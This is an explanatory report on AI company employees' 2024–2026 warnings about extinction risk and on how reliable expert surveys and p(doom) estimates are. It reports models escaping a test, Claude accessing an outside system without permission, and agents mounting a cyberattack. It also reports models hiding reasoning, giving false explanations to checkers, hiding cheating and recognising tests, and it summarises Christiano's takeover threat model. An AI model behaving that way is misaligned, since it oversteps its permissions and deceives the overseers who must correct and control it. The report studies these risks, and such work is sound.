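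The companies' own staff at first warned mostly in private. In March 2024 the firm Gladstone AI published a report for the US State Department. The firm had spoken to more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* reports that one employee worried their laboratory could not stop an AGI from escaping, even though the laboratory thought AGI might arrive soon. Many employees thought they would lose influence over their employers' decisions if they went public.

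Staff at OpenAI also had a financial reason to keep quiet. The company asked departing staff to promise not to criticise it, and its paperwork allowed it to cancel the shares of anyone who refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned in April 2024, refused to sign and expected to lose most of his family's wealth. After journalists reported the agreements that May, OpenAI released former employees from them. It said it had never cancelled shares that an employee had already earned, and promised not to. The silence of people who left OpenAI before 2024 is therefore weak evidence that they were not worried.

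In the same month, OpenAI lost the two leaders of its team for aligning superintelligence. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist and co-founder, left without publicly criticizing the company. Jan Leike wrote on X (formerly Twitter) that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He soon joined Anthropic.

On 4 June 2024, thirteen people published an open letter asking for a "right to warn". Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* counts eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously. The signatories listed human extinction among the possible results of losing control of AI, and said confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns. They wanted companies to stop banning criticism, to set up an anonymous channel for reporting risks, and not to punish employees who went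 public after other channels had failed.

Platformer complained that the letter's signatories called OpenAI reckless but gave few details. The complaint is partly unfair, because the signatories were objecting to the agreements that stopped them from giving details. Still, readers could not check whether the danger inside the company was as serious as the letter implied.

Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril". His warning was vaguer than Leike's. He described AI as one of several connected crises and made no specific accusation against Anthropic.

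The largest warning from employees came in July 2026, after news that OpenAI's models had escaped from a test. In an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", staff of the frontier companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, a much more modest request than the ban the 2025 signatories had wanted. Lichtenberg puts the number of signatories at over 1,100, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and co-founders of Anthropic. Employees of Google and Meta also signed, including Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment and risk.

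Most employees who spoke out before 2026 had left their companies or stayed anonymous. The July signatories used their names and kept their jobs. Junior employees also had less reason to fear that signing would harm their careers, because founders and a chief scientist were on the list.

### 8 to 12 September 2026

OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra on Thursday 3 September. "Welcome to the AGI era," said the company's president, Greg Brockman. Moments earlier, OpenAI had admitted that it was becoming less able to control or even monitor its systems, according to a Reuters reconstruction of the month's events published in the Cyprus Mail.

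Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* describes OpenAI researchers celebrating the following Tuesday, 8 September, because they believed an internal model had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of well-known unsolved problems in mathematics. But Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, posted that for the first time he was asking himself whether things were moving too fast. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) notes that he wrote this hours before a much less senior researcher made the subject famous.

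That researcher was Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old from Britain. He announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic that day, after three years of pretraining research at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Crowdfund Insider's *Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resigns, Warning Labs Are Racing Toward Uncontrollable AI* explains pretraining as feeding models enormous datasets to make them more capable. Coxon wrote that both companies were racing to build self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". In his next post, he said that the people who build AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade ends. He added that executives spoke carefully to the press but expressed fear in private.

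The rest of the thread got less attention. The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* goes through it post by post. Coxon thought many people at OpenAI had not fully grasped what was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic had grasped it but felt compelled to race because somebody less careful might otherwise get there first. He was optimistic that American companies could agree to slow down, but thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. He ended by asking researchers at the companies whether they were willing to start large training runs without understanding the systems those runs would produce.

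According to Mint's *How would AI actually kill us all?*, Evan Hubinger replied within minutes. He wrote, "Jacob is correct here," and gave the estimate of over 10% that made headlines. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* also quotes Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising systems too capable for people to check directly. Marks wrote that extinction or something similarly bad might be only a few years away, and that senior employees were generally more worried than junior ones. Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, said he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1% better chance that people would survive. Joe Benton, another safety researcher there, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

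These replies are good evidence that some of Coxon's colleagues believed what he said they did. All four men worked on safety, though, and people who choose that work are likely to be more worried than the engineers who make the models faster or sell them. The claim Hubinger agreed with also had a later deadline than Coxon's, ten years away rather than the end of the decade, which was about four years away.

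On Wednesday 9 September Coxon gave an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He said he had worked at Anthropic for only four months and had left two months before he would have received any shares. He still owned shares in OpenAI. He had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he expected the pressure to race would eventually make companies skip steps in overseeing their models. He also said models now regularly recognised when someone was testing them.

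Coxon was describing the beliefs of Anthropic's staff and predicting how the company would behave under pressure, not exposing misconduct. Some critics thought he had too little experience to make such claims. Ian Bremmer, a political scientist, wrote that he was surprised anyone could reach such a definite conclusion "after six weeks on the job". That figure conflicts with the one Coxon gave, and it leaves out Coxon's time at OpenAI. A reporter at Fortune (2026) complained instead that yet another doomsday post had left the public anxious and unsure what to do next.

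Paul Christiano joined the board of the foundation that controls OpenAI on the same Wednesday. He co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's ratings of their answers, which made ChatGPT possible. He had just spent two years as head of safety at the US government's main AI agency. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". His statement was about loss of control rather than extinction.

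By Thursday 10 September, politicians were also voicing concern. Republican Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and left-wing Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development. In Britain, a former Treasury minister asked for an international treaty on superintelligence. Kokotajlo also appeared that week on Joe Rogan's podcast, which has one of the largest audiences in the world. On the day of that episode, Anthropic disclosed another case in which a version of Claude had accessed an outside system without permission.

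On Friday 11 September a group of AI researchers said they had found evidence that OpenAI's agents were behind a cyberattack in May. On Saturday Amodei published his essay calling on the industry to slow down, and Altman and Musk quickly agreed with him.

Benton also left Anthropic around this time, though his departure got far less attention than Coxon's. The exact day is unclear, but Lichtenberg still described him as a researcher there on 10 September, and he had quit by the time Reuters interviewed him for its reconstruction the following week. He said there was "no way to oversee" AI systems "at the scale at which we're training them". He thought that if companies continued at their present pace, they would not see problems quickly enough to fix them.

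### Why Coxon's warning spread

More senior people had already said publicly nearly everything that Coxon told the public. He stood out because he reached more people, as a comparison with two earlier resignations shows.

| Who resigned | Position | Main message | Views on X |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leike, May 2024 | Co-leader of OpenAI's team for aligning superintelligence | OpenAI puts products before safety | 6.1 million |
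| Sharma, February 2026 | Researcher on Anthropic's safeguards team | The world is in peril | About 1 million in two days |
| Coxon, September 2026 | Pretraining researcher, four months at Anthropic | AI companies are gambling with our lives | 169 million in about a week |

The first two counts come from Lichtenberg and the third from a copy of Coxon's post in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*, by Osterhout (2026). They don't show how many people saw the posts. A description accompanying Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) said that 100 million people had seen them, but X counts another view when the same person sees a post again. The famous sentence about AI killing everyone was in Coxon's second post, which had 24 million views when Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced it on 10 September. Many people who saw the first post probably learned about the extinction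 claim from the news or from someone else's reply.

Lichtenberg's main explanation is that Americans had turned against the AI industry for other reasons. When Hinton left Google in 2023, data centres were not a political issue. Most Americans came to oppose them only in February and March 2026, around when Sharma resigned. By September, people who disliked the AI companies because of high electricity bills were more willing to believe that the companies were also reckless with human lives.

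NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) suggests that incidents over the summer also made Coxon's concerns more salient. In 2024 an employee who talked about losing control of AI was making a prediction, but by September 2026 OpenAI's agents had attacked a real company, and investigators had recently published details of how the agents did it. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on that investigation for METR, wrote that the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

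Neither explanation is enough by itself. The July letter also followed the escape, at a time when data centres were already unpopular, and it had over 1,100 signatories, yet it caused far less alarm. One likely reason is that it was a request to the government for policy tools, which is hard to turn into a story. Coxon was a young man who had given up a great deal of money and said plainly that his colleagues expected they might kill everyone.

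The replies from Anthropic probably made the biggest difference. Newport argues in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that they were more shocking than the resignation, because former employees had made such claims before. Readers could dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled employee who had been at the company for four months, but it was much harder to dismiss the head of its alignment science team, who still worked there and publicly agreed with him. The replies also gave journalists a second story within minutes of the first.

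Luck may have played a part as well. Lichtenberg cites the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who describe an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, so they repeat it and others hear it more often. A cascade can start by accident, for example when an influential account shares a post early. In a 2006 experiment, the sociologist Matthew Salganik and his colleagues put listeners into separate groups and showed them which songs others in their group were downloading. Different songs became hits in different groups, although every group had the same songs to choose from. If Coxon had posted a week earlier, he might have got a few million views.

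A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the 169 million views are not evidence about whether AI will kill anyone. A reader who found Leike unconvincing in 2024 has no reason to find Coxon more convincing just because more people saw his post. The reports on what the agents had done are a better reason to reconsider.

### From September to November 2026

Coxon's message was familiar inside the companies. "Jacob took the group chat public," one Anthropic employee wrote in an internal conversation. *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday*, a New York Times report published in The Straits Times, quotes the conversation and draws on interviews with a dozen employees of several companies. Six people said some staff were urging executives to pause development until proper safeguards existed. Others formed groups to work for lasting safeguards,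 including the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff.

Not everyone who resigned that autumn was warning about extinction. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left in October and said that the companies were not nearly careful enough. He wanted them to develop a stronger safety culture, which he thought mattered more than specific rules. Zvi writes in a sympathetic blog post, *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, that Robinson is not especially worried about existential risk. A list of "AI insiders who have quit in protest" will therefore include people who disagree about whether AI could end humanity.

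Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies how AI systems might escape human control, published video interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and DeepMind, compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of DeepMind put it at 10% or more, which he called absurdly high, and said he would leave if he did not believe his work reduced the risk. Mary Phuong, also of DeepMind, encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her salary.

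The interviews are useful because they let people explain their reasons at length, which they can't do in a post on X. But the interviews don't show how common these views are. Palisade acknowledges that the sample is not representative, according to SMARTmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. It found people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to accept, and safety teams were overrepresented. Palisade had also released only 12 of the 22 interviews it had recorded. Jeffrey Ladish, the only person from Anthropic in the series, has led Palisade.

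### Christiano's lectures

Christiano gave the most detailed of the new warnings in three public lectures in Toronto, beginning on 9 November. Hinton, for whom the lecture series is named, introduced him. The transcript, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), opens with what Christiano called his most important sentence, that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years".

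He defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, as humans do now. Anyone who wanted to stop them, even the American president, would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the US army. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover or soon afterwards, but said it would be terrible even if they survived. In this report's terms, he was warning of disempowerment first and extinction second. He told his audience that for most of them "the most likely reason they will die is because of an AI accident".

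Christiano argued that present training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie or manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to hide it better. He thought the agents in the Hugging Face attack had followed almost the same course that an attempted takeover would. The main differences were that they did not treat humans as obstacles and were not trying to take over completely.

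In the second lecture he explained why he thought this could soon become much more dangerous. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports one of his examples, a test made up of freelance jobs that take a person about ten hours. AI systems now completed about 40% of them acceptably, up from under 2% a year earlier. He also claimed that AI had brought more progress in mathematics in October than the field had made in the previous decade. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he then asked what would happen if the same thing occurred in machine learning, the research that produces AI itself. He admitted that machine learning is "messier" than mathematics and needs more computing power, but companies are also investing far more in automating it.

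The comparison has a real weakness because a computer can check a mathematical proof almost immediately, while researchers may need weeks and expensive chips to find out whether a new training method works. Progress in mathematics is therefore only moderate evidence that AI research will speed up as much. Christiano put the chance of a sustained acceleration at about two thirds, up from one half two months earlier, and said he had little confidence in the data.

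Some of the better evidence is secret. Christiano said that three METR researchers had spent weeks at Anthropic examining private data and had reached a conclusion similar to his. He complained that they could not publish their results. Until Anthropic releases the data, outsiders have to decide how far to trust the people who have seen it.

His view had become more alarming since September, but probably by less than the headlines suggested. Infobae says that in September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. In November he said there would be a roughly even chance of a takeover if people built AI as fast and as carelessly as they could. He did not expect them to do that, so the two estimates are not directly comparable. He also said that no quantitative model exists for the risk and that any number is a subjective opinion.

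In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Christiano said there was a "reasonable chance" that within a year AI systems would be much better than humans at almost everything. Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, finds Christiano's argument remarkably close to what he might have said ten years earlier, apart from the timing. Christiano did not invent his theory to fit the events of 2026, and some of those events are what one would expect if it were right. But someone who has held a theory for a decade may also be quick to see confirmation of it.

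Christiano was speaking for himself and not for OpenAI, but he sits on the committee that oversees the company's safety and security. Unlike Coxon, who had resigned because he could not change what the companies were doing, Christiano had recently accepted a position that might let him do so.

### Late November

Later in the month Axios published accounts from more than two dozen sources about unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, the sources said that some models had hidden how they reached their answers or given false explanations to satisfy the people checking them, and that in some tests models had been difficult or impossible to control. Some employees thought the companies should stop training new models. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic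 said it might hold back "even when it costs us".

Many of the complaints from the same employees were about their bosses. According to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*, several thought that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. In September, however, Marks had written that the most senior people tended to be the most worried. He may have been thinking of senior researchers rather than executives, or of Anthropic alone. Either way, one employee's account of the mood in a company is weaker evidence than a survey of its staff.

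On 26 November the AI researcher Nikola Jurkovic posted an open letter on X that was more personal than most of these warnings. Webdunia's Hindi report *‘2027 में कोविड से भी बड़ा संकट ला सकता है AI'* (2026) gives his main claims. He thought there was roughly a 50% chance that humanity would be dead or disempowered by the end of 2030 unless companies deliberately slowed down. He also thought that AI might cause more disruption in 2027 than COVID had, through a system that escaped control, a biological weapon, or officials who carelessly handed their power to AI. He advised families to store about two weeks of food and water, and some cash in case online banking failed. Friends of his who had recently become parents worried that their children might not live to start school.

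Jurkovic's advice shows how much the warnings had changed since 2015, when scientists were asking one another for more research. Two weeks of food would help in a cyberattack on the power grid or the banks, but not against extinction. People can soon check his forecast for 2027. If the year passes without a disruption on the scale of COVID, that will be evidence against it, but much weaker evidence against his warning about 2030.

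## How likely do experts think it is, and what are their numbers worth?

The people who gave alarming estimates in the autumn of 2026 all chose to speak, so their numbers may well be higher than those of colleagues who said nothing. Surveys can reach some of those colleagues. The best-known survey is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace and her research project, AI Impacts, have run four times since 2016.

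### What AI researchers answered

In the autumn of 2023 AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at one of six leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,778 of them, or 15%, took part. AI Impacts asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which covers more than extinction. It gave each researcher one of three versions of the question at random.

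| Version of the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Future AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Depending on the version, between 41% and 51% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10%.

Researchers gave higher numbers in answer to the second version, even though losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI could destroy or disempower humanity and so can't be more likely than all of them together. No one contradicted themselves, because each researcher saw only one version. But the gap is unlikely to be chance in samples of this size, and the same thing had happened in 2022. Perhaps naming a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine. In a 1993 experiment, the psychologist Eric Johnson and his colleagues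 found that people would pay more for flight insurance against terrorism than for insurance against death for any reason.

The means are also far above the medians, because a few high answers pull a mean up. Suppose ten researchers answer 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 40% and 90%. The median is 5% and the mean is 16.4%, but without the two highest answers the mean would be about 4%. A journalist could truthfully report either 5% or 16% as the researchers' estimate. The median better describes the typical researcher. But someone who had to pick one number, with no idea which of the ten was right, should pick something closer to the mean, since the two pessimists might be right.

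Nearly all the researchers also answered a broader question about the long-run effects of AI that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. They divided 100% among outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction given as the example of an extremely bad one. The median probability for extremely bad outcomes was 5% and the mean was 9%. About two thirds thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of that group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

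AI Impacts published the next edition, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. Only about 10% of those contacted replied this time. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the median answer to the first version of the question doubled to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across all three versions, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

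The doubling overstates how much opinion changed. Researchers tend to pick round numbers, so the median tends to stay at 5% until half of them say 10% or more, and then it jumps. In 2023 the share saying 10% or more was already above 40% for every version of the question, so fewer than one researcher in ten had to move from 5% to 10% to double the median.

Even worried researchers disagreed about what to do: 34% said faster AI progress would make them most optimistic about the next five years, and 34% said slower progress would. Far more of them were seriously concerned about false information such as deepfakes (83%) than about powerful AI with badly chosen goals (46%). Portfolio also mentions another survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. This is compatible with the AI Impacts results, because someone can put the chance of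 extinction at 10% and still worry more about harms that seem almost certain.

Both large AI Impacts samples predate the Hugging Face attack by at least a year and a half. Playtech's Romanian article *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a smaller poll from October 2026, in which the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers. About 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 8% found it not at all plausible. Because the sample is small and a "major risk" could mean many things, the poll is weak evidence on whether researchers' estimates of extinction have changed.

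### Experts against superforecasters

Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record in forecasting competitions, mostly on political and economic questions with answers a year or two away.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that Tetlock co-founded, ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. They made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and tried to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Press reports often leave out the superforecasters' figure. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, for example, gives the tournament's estimate as near 3% without mentioning the superforecasters.

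Months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap, so the Institute ran a follow-up in 2023 to find out why. It paired eleven people worried about AI with eleven sceptics, most of them superforecasters, and had them argue for eight weeks. The worried group's median estimate for an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

The two groups mostly agreed about what would happen by 2030 but disagreed about how quickly the world can change after that. The sceptics thought big changes usually take longer than people expect, and wanted strong evidence before making an exception for AI. But they still put the chance of some extremely bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years at about 30%, compared with the worried group's 40%. Much of the disagreement was therefore about timing, and the sceptics' figure of 0.12% doesn't mean they thought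 AI was safe.

The most useful question for telling the groups apart was whether evaluators such as METR would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even a clear answer would have narrowed the gap between them only slightly.

The Institute also runs a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the panel's forecasts from May and June 2026 for a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. That would be over 800 million deaths, but not extinction. The median expert put the probability of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, so that AI remains a capable assistant. If progress is rapid, so that AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work, the median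 expert put it at 10%.

To get one number from this, a reader has to decide how likely rapid progress is. Treating the two scenarios as equally likely, and ignoring everything in between, gives 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 10% = 6%. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts put the chance of a catastrophe of this size at 12%, and superforecasters put it at about 2%. That tournament had a different panel of experts, so the difference between 12% and 6% is not evidence that experts have become less worried.

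Some figures that look similar are about much smaller disasters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds, and they saw one another's reasoning between rounds. The experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than 10% likely to have a catastrophic outcome by 2030. But the study counted a loss of $100 billion as catastrophic, which is less than the damage Hurricane Katrina did.

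### What individuals have said

The figures in newspapers mostly come from individuals. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Hubinger's, and *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives two more pessimistic ones, from Irving and from Marcus Williams of OpenAI. The table lists these with older estimates. Chief executives have also given odds, but the people in the table are known mainly for their research.

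| Speaker | Date | Event | Period | Estimate | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LeCun | By 2024 | AI wipes out humanity | None | Below 0.01% | None |
| Hinton | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | 10% is "not unreasonable" | None |
| Hubinger | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Over 10% | None |
| Nanda | Autumn 2026 | Extinction | None | At least 10% | None |
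| Christiano | September 2026 | Catastrophic loss of control | Three years | 15% | None |
| Bengio | 2023 | AI turns out catastrophic | None | About 20% | None |
| Irving | Autumn 2026 | Extinction | None | About 50% | None |
| Jurkovic | November 2026 | Humanity is dead or disempowered | To the end of 2030 | About 50% | No deliberate slowdown |
| Williams | September 2026 | Extinction | Three years | 70%, reportedly | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |
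| Yampolskiy | 2024 | AI wipes out humanity | 100 years | 99.9% | None |

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, gives such a high estimate because he thinks controlling a superintelligence is impossible in principle. His estimate is about ten thousand times LeCun's, so although both men understand the technology, at least one of them must be badly wrong.

Some of the differences are smaller than they look, because the estimates come with different conditions. Williams's 70%, for instance, applies only if governments don't regulate AI and companies don't slow down together.

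The agreement around 10% may also be less impressive than it looks. According to International Business Times, Hinton gave his estimate to the BBC in the same week as Hubinger's post, when news programmes were discussing 10%. He was probably endorsing a number already in circulation. Chatbots may be an extreme example of such repetition. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 models from 33 developers gave a median of 10% when asked AI Impacts' question. The researchers think the models were probably echoing published surveys, among other things in their training. If so, the models' answers add no independent evidence to those surveys.

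Bengio seems to prefer comparisons to numbers lately. He has called the present path "playing Russian roulette with humanity", which would mean a chance of about 17% with one bullet in six chambers, though he presumably didn't mean it as an estimate. Soares doesn't give a number either, but he told Scripps News (*How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*) that the death of literally everyone is "the most likely outcome".

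### One man's several numbers

In April 2023 Christiano became so tired of people misquoting his p(doom) that he published a breakdown of it.

| Event | Probability | How he got there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI takes over | 22% | 15% for systems that people build, 7% for systems that those systems later build |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% from a takeover, 9% from other causes such as war |
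| Humanity has irreversibly ruined its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover, 9% mass death without a takeover, 15% everything else |

By "powerful AI" he meant AI good enough to make human labour obsolete. The last 15% covers outcomes such as a permanent dictatorship.

A newspaper could have reported his p(doom) as 20%, 22% or 46%. None of these is his probability of extinction, because "most humans die" leaves survivors. His figures also imply an 11% chance that AI takes over and most people live (the 22% chance of a takeover minus the 11% chance of one that kills most people). Counting only deaths would leave out this half of his takeover risk.

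He warned readers not to treat the numbers as precise, and said he might answer 50% one day and 33% or 66% another without having learned anything new. Decimal places in such estimates are therefore meaningless, and a change from 10% to 15% in somebody's p(doom) is too small to matter.

### Deadlines

The meaning of a probability also depends on the period it covers. If Hubinger's 10% over ten years were spread evenly, the yearly risk would be about 1.05%, because a 98.95% chance of surviving each year gives a 90% chance of surviving all ten. The yearly risk is slightly more than 1% because the risk in later years applies only if people have survived the earlier ones.

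The typical researcher in the 2023 survey gave 5% over a hundred years, which comes to about 0.05% a year. Hubinger's yearly risk is some twenty times greater, although 10% and 5% look close together in a headline. (The survey question also included disempowerment, so for extinction alone the gap is presumably wider.)

Hardly anyone who worries about AI thinks the risk is constant, however. Most expect it to be low until somebody builds a superintelligence and high soon afterwards. Christiano's figures from September 2026, 4% within one year and 15% within three, fit this pattern. A constant 4% a year would add up to only 11.5% over three years, so he must have thought the second and third years would be more dangerous than the first.

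### Who answered, and what they were asked

About 85% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not reply. If worried people were more likely to answer, the results would be too high, and this kind of selection can have a huge effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a Harvard audience, asked almost the same question before a talk on the subject, gave a mean answer of 50.5%, compared with the researchers' 16.2%. People who choose to attend a talk about extinction are evidently not typical, though the Harvard question also differed slightly and was asked more than two years later.

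Grace argues in *FAQ* that this did not happen to her survey. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", most participants were paid, and about 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few can have quit over a question about extinction. Her best evidence is that the median was also 5% among researchers who said they had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Worried enthusiasts therefore can't explain why the median was that high.

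This doesn't rule out all bias, but some of the remaining bias probably makes the numbers too low. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to reply and gave higher estimates when they did. The survey also misses many people at frontier companies, which publish less than they used to. These employees have seen the newest models, but they may also have joined because they already expected AI to become very powerful.

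Many of the researchers who do answer know little about the argument they are judging. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts about safety research. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the usual name for Bostrom's point that resources and survival are useful for almost any aim. The least worried experts tended to be the least familiar with such ideas. Perhaps they would worry more if they knew the argument, or perhaps only people who are already worried read about it, in which case reading more would not change a sceptic's mind.

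The wording of the question is a bigger problem than the sample. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute on college graduates. The graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI fell by a factor of nearly a million when the researchers first gave them examples of rare events, such as a one in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for odds in the form "one in X". Grace doubts that AI researchers' estimates would fall in the same way, because someone who meant 0.0001% could have typed 0% or 1%, and because researchers who had thought hard about the subject gave numbers similar to or slightly higher than those of the rest. This is a fair defence of her sample, but the experiment still shows that an ordinary person's "5%" may not be a stable belief.

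AI researchers give inconsistent answers to other questions. In 2023 they forecast a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every occupation by 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close together.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that asking people for a probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. The objection has some force, since a person who had never considered extinction might feel that 0% was a rash answer. Grace concedes a different problem, which is that the question combined extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and some researchers' comments suggest that they had something other than extinction in mind. The answers therefore can't be used to work out how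 likely researchers think it is that everyone will die.

### No past cases and little track record

Insurers use records of past fires to estimate the chance that a house will burn down. Experts have no such records for AI, because no one has ever built a superintelligence, as far as anyone knows, and no one would be left to learn from one that killed everyone.

Waiting will not settle the matter quickly either. Suppose Hubinger puts the chance of extinction by 2036 at 10%, a sceptic puts it at 0.01%, and a reader thinks each equally likely to be right. The chance of surviving to 2036 is 90% if Hubinger is right and 99.99% if the sceptic is. If everyone is still alive then, the reader should lower the weight she gives Hubinger's estimate only from 50% to about 47%, or 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.9999). A moderate p(doom) therefore barely meets the standard cited by Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety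 engineer now at the AI Now Institute, who told Scripps News that scientific claims have to be falsifiable.

Bolder forecasts are easier to check. If three years passed with no regulation and no slowdown, the same reader's confidence in Williams's 70% forecast would drop from 50% to 23%.

The same people have also answered easier questions about AI, and their record is poor. In 2023, the AI Impacts respondents thought it would take 27 years for AI to have an even chance of solving something like a Millennium Prize problem. Three years later, researchers at OpenAI believed one of their models had solved one. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert expected an AI system to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2035. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

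Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress, and the superforecasters, despite their record of forecasting politics, underestimated it more. Anyone who thinks faster progress means more danger has a reason to raise the tournament's risk estimates, especially the superforecasters'. The reason is fairly weak, though, because someone who misjudges when AI will do difficult mathematics can still be right about whether it would kill anyone.

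### Whether the numbers mean anything

In an essay first published in 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor describe three ways to justify a probability. The first is to count past cases, as insurers do, but there are no past cases of AI causing human extinction. The second is to calculate from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do for asteroids using known orbits and physics, but nobody has such a theory of how AI systems will behave. That leaves the third, personal judgement, and they don't think a government should restrict what its citizens do based on someone's judgement merely because it is expressed as a percentage.

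They also argue that a good record on ordinary questions does not show that someone can forecast rare disasters. Suppose several kinds of disaster each have a true probability of one in ten thousand. A forecaster who says 1% for each overestimates the risk by a factor of a hundred, but she will look almost as accurate as a perfect forecaster as long as none of them happens.

Grace agrees that researchers' estimates are not reliable forecasts, but she gives two reasons to collect them. First, people used to say that nobody who worked in AI was worried about extinction, which could reasonably have reassured the public if it were true. The surveys show that it was false, even if every number in them is wrong. Second, governments rely on guesses whatever they do. A minister who decides not to regulate AI because the danger is "speculative" has also estimated the danger, without stating the estimate.

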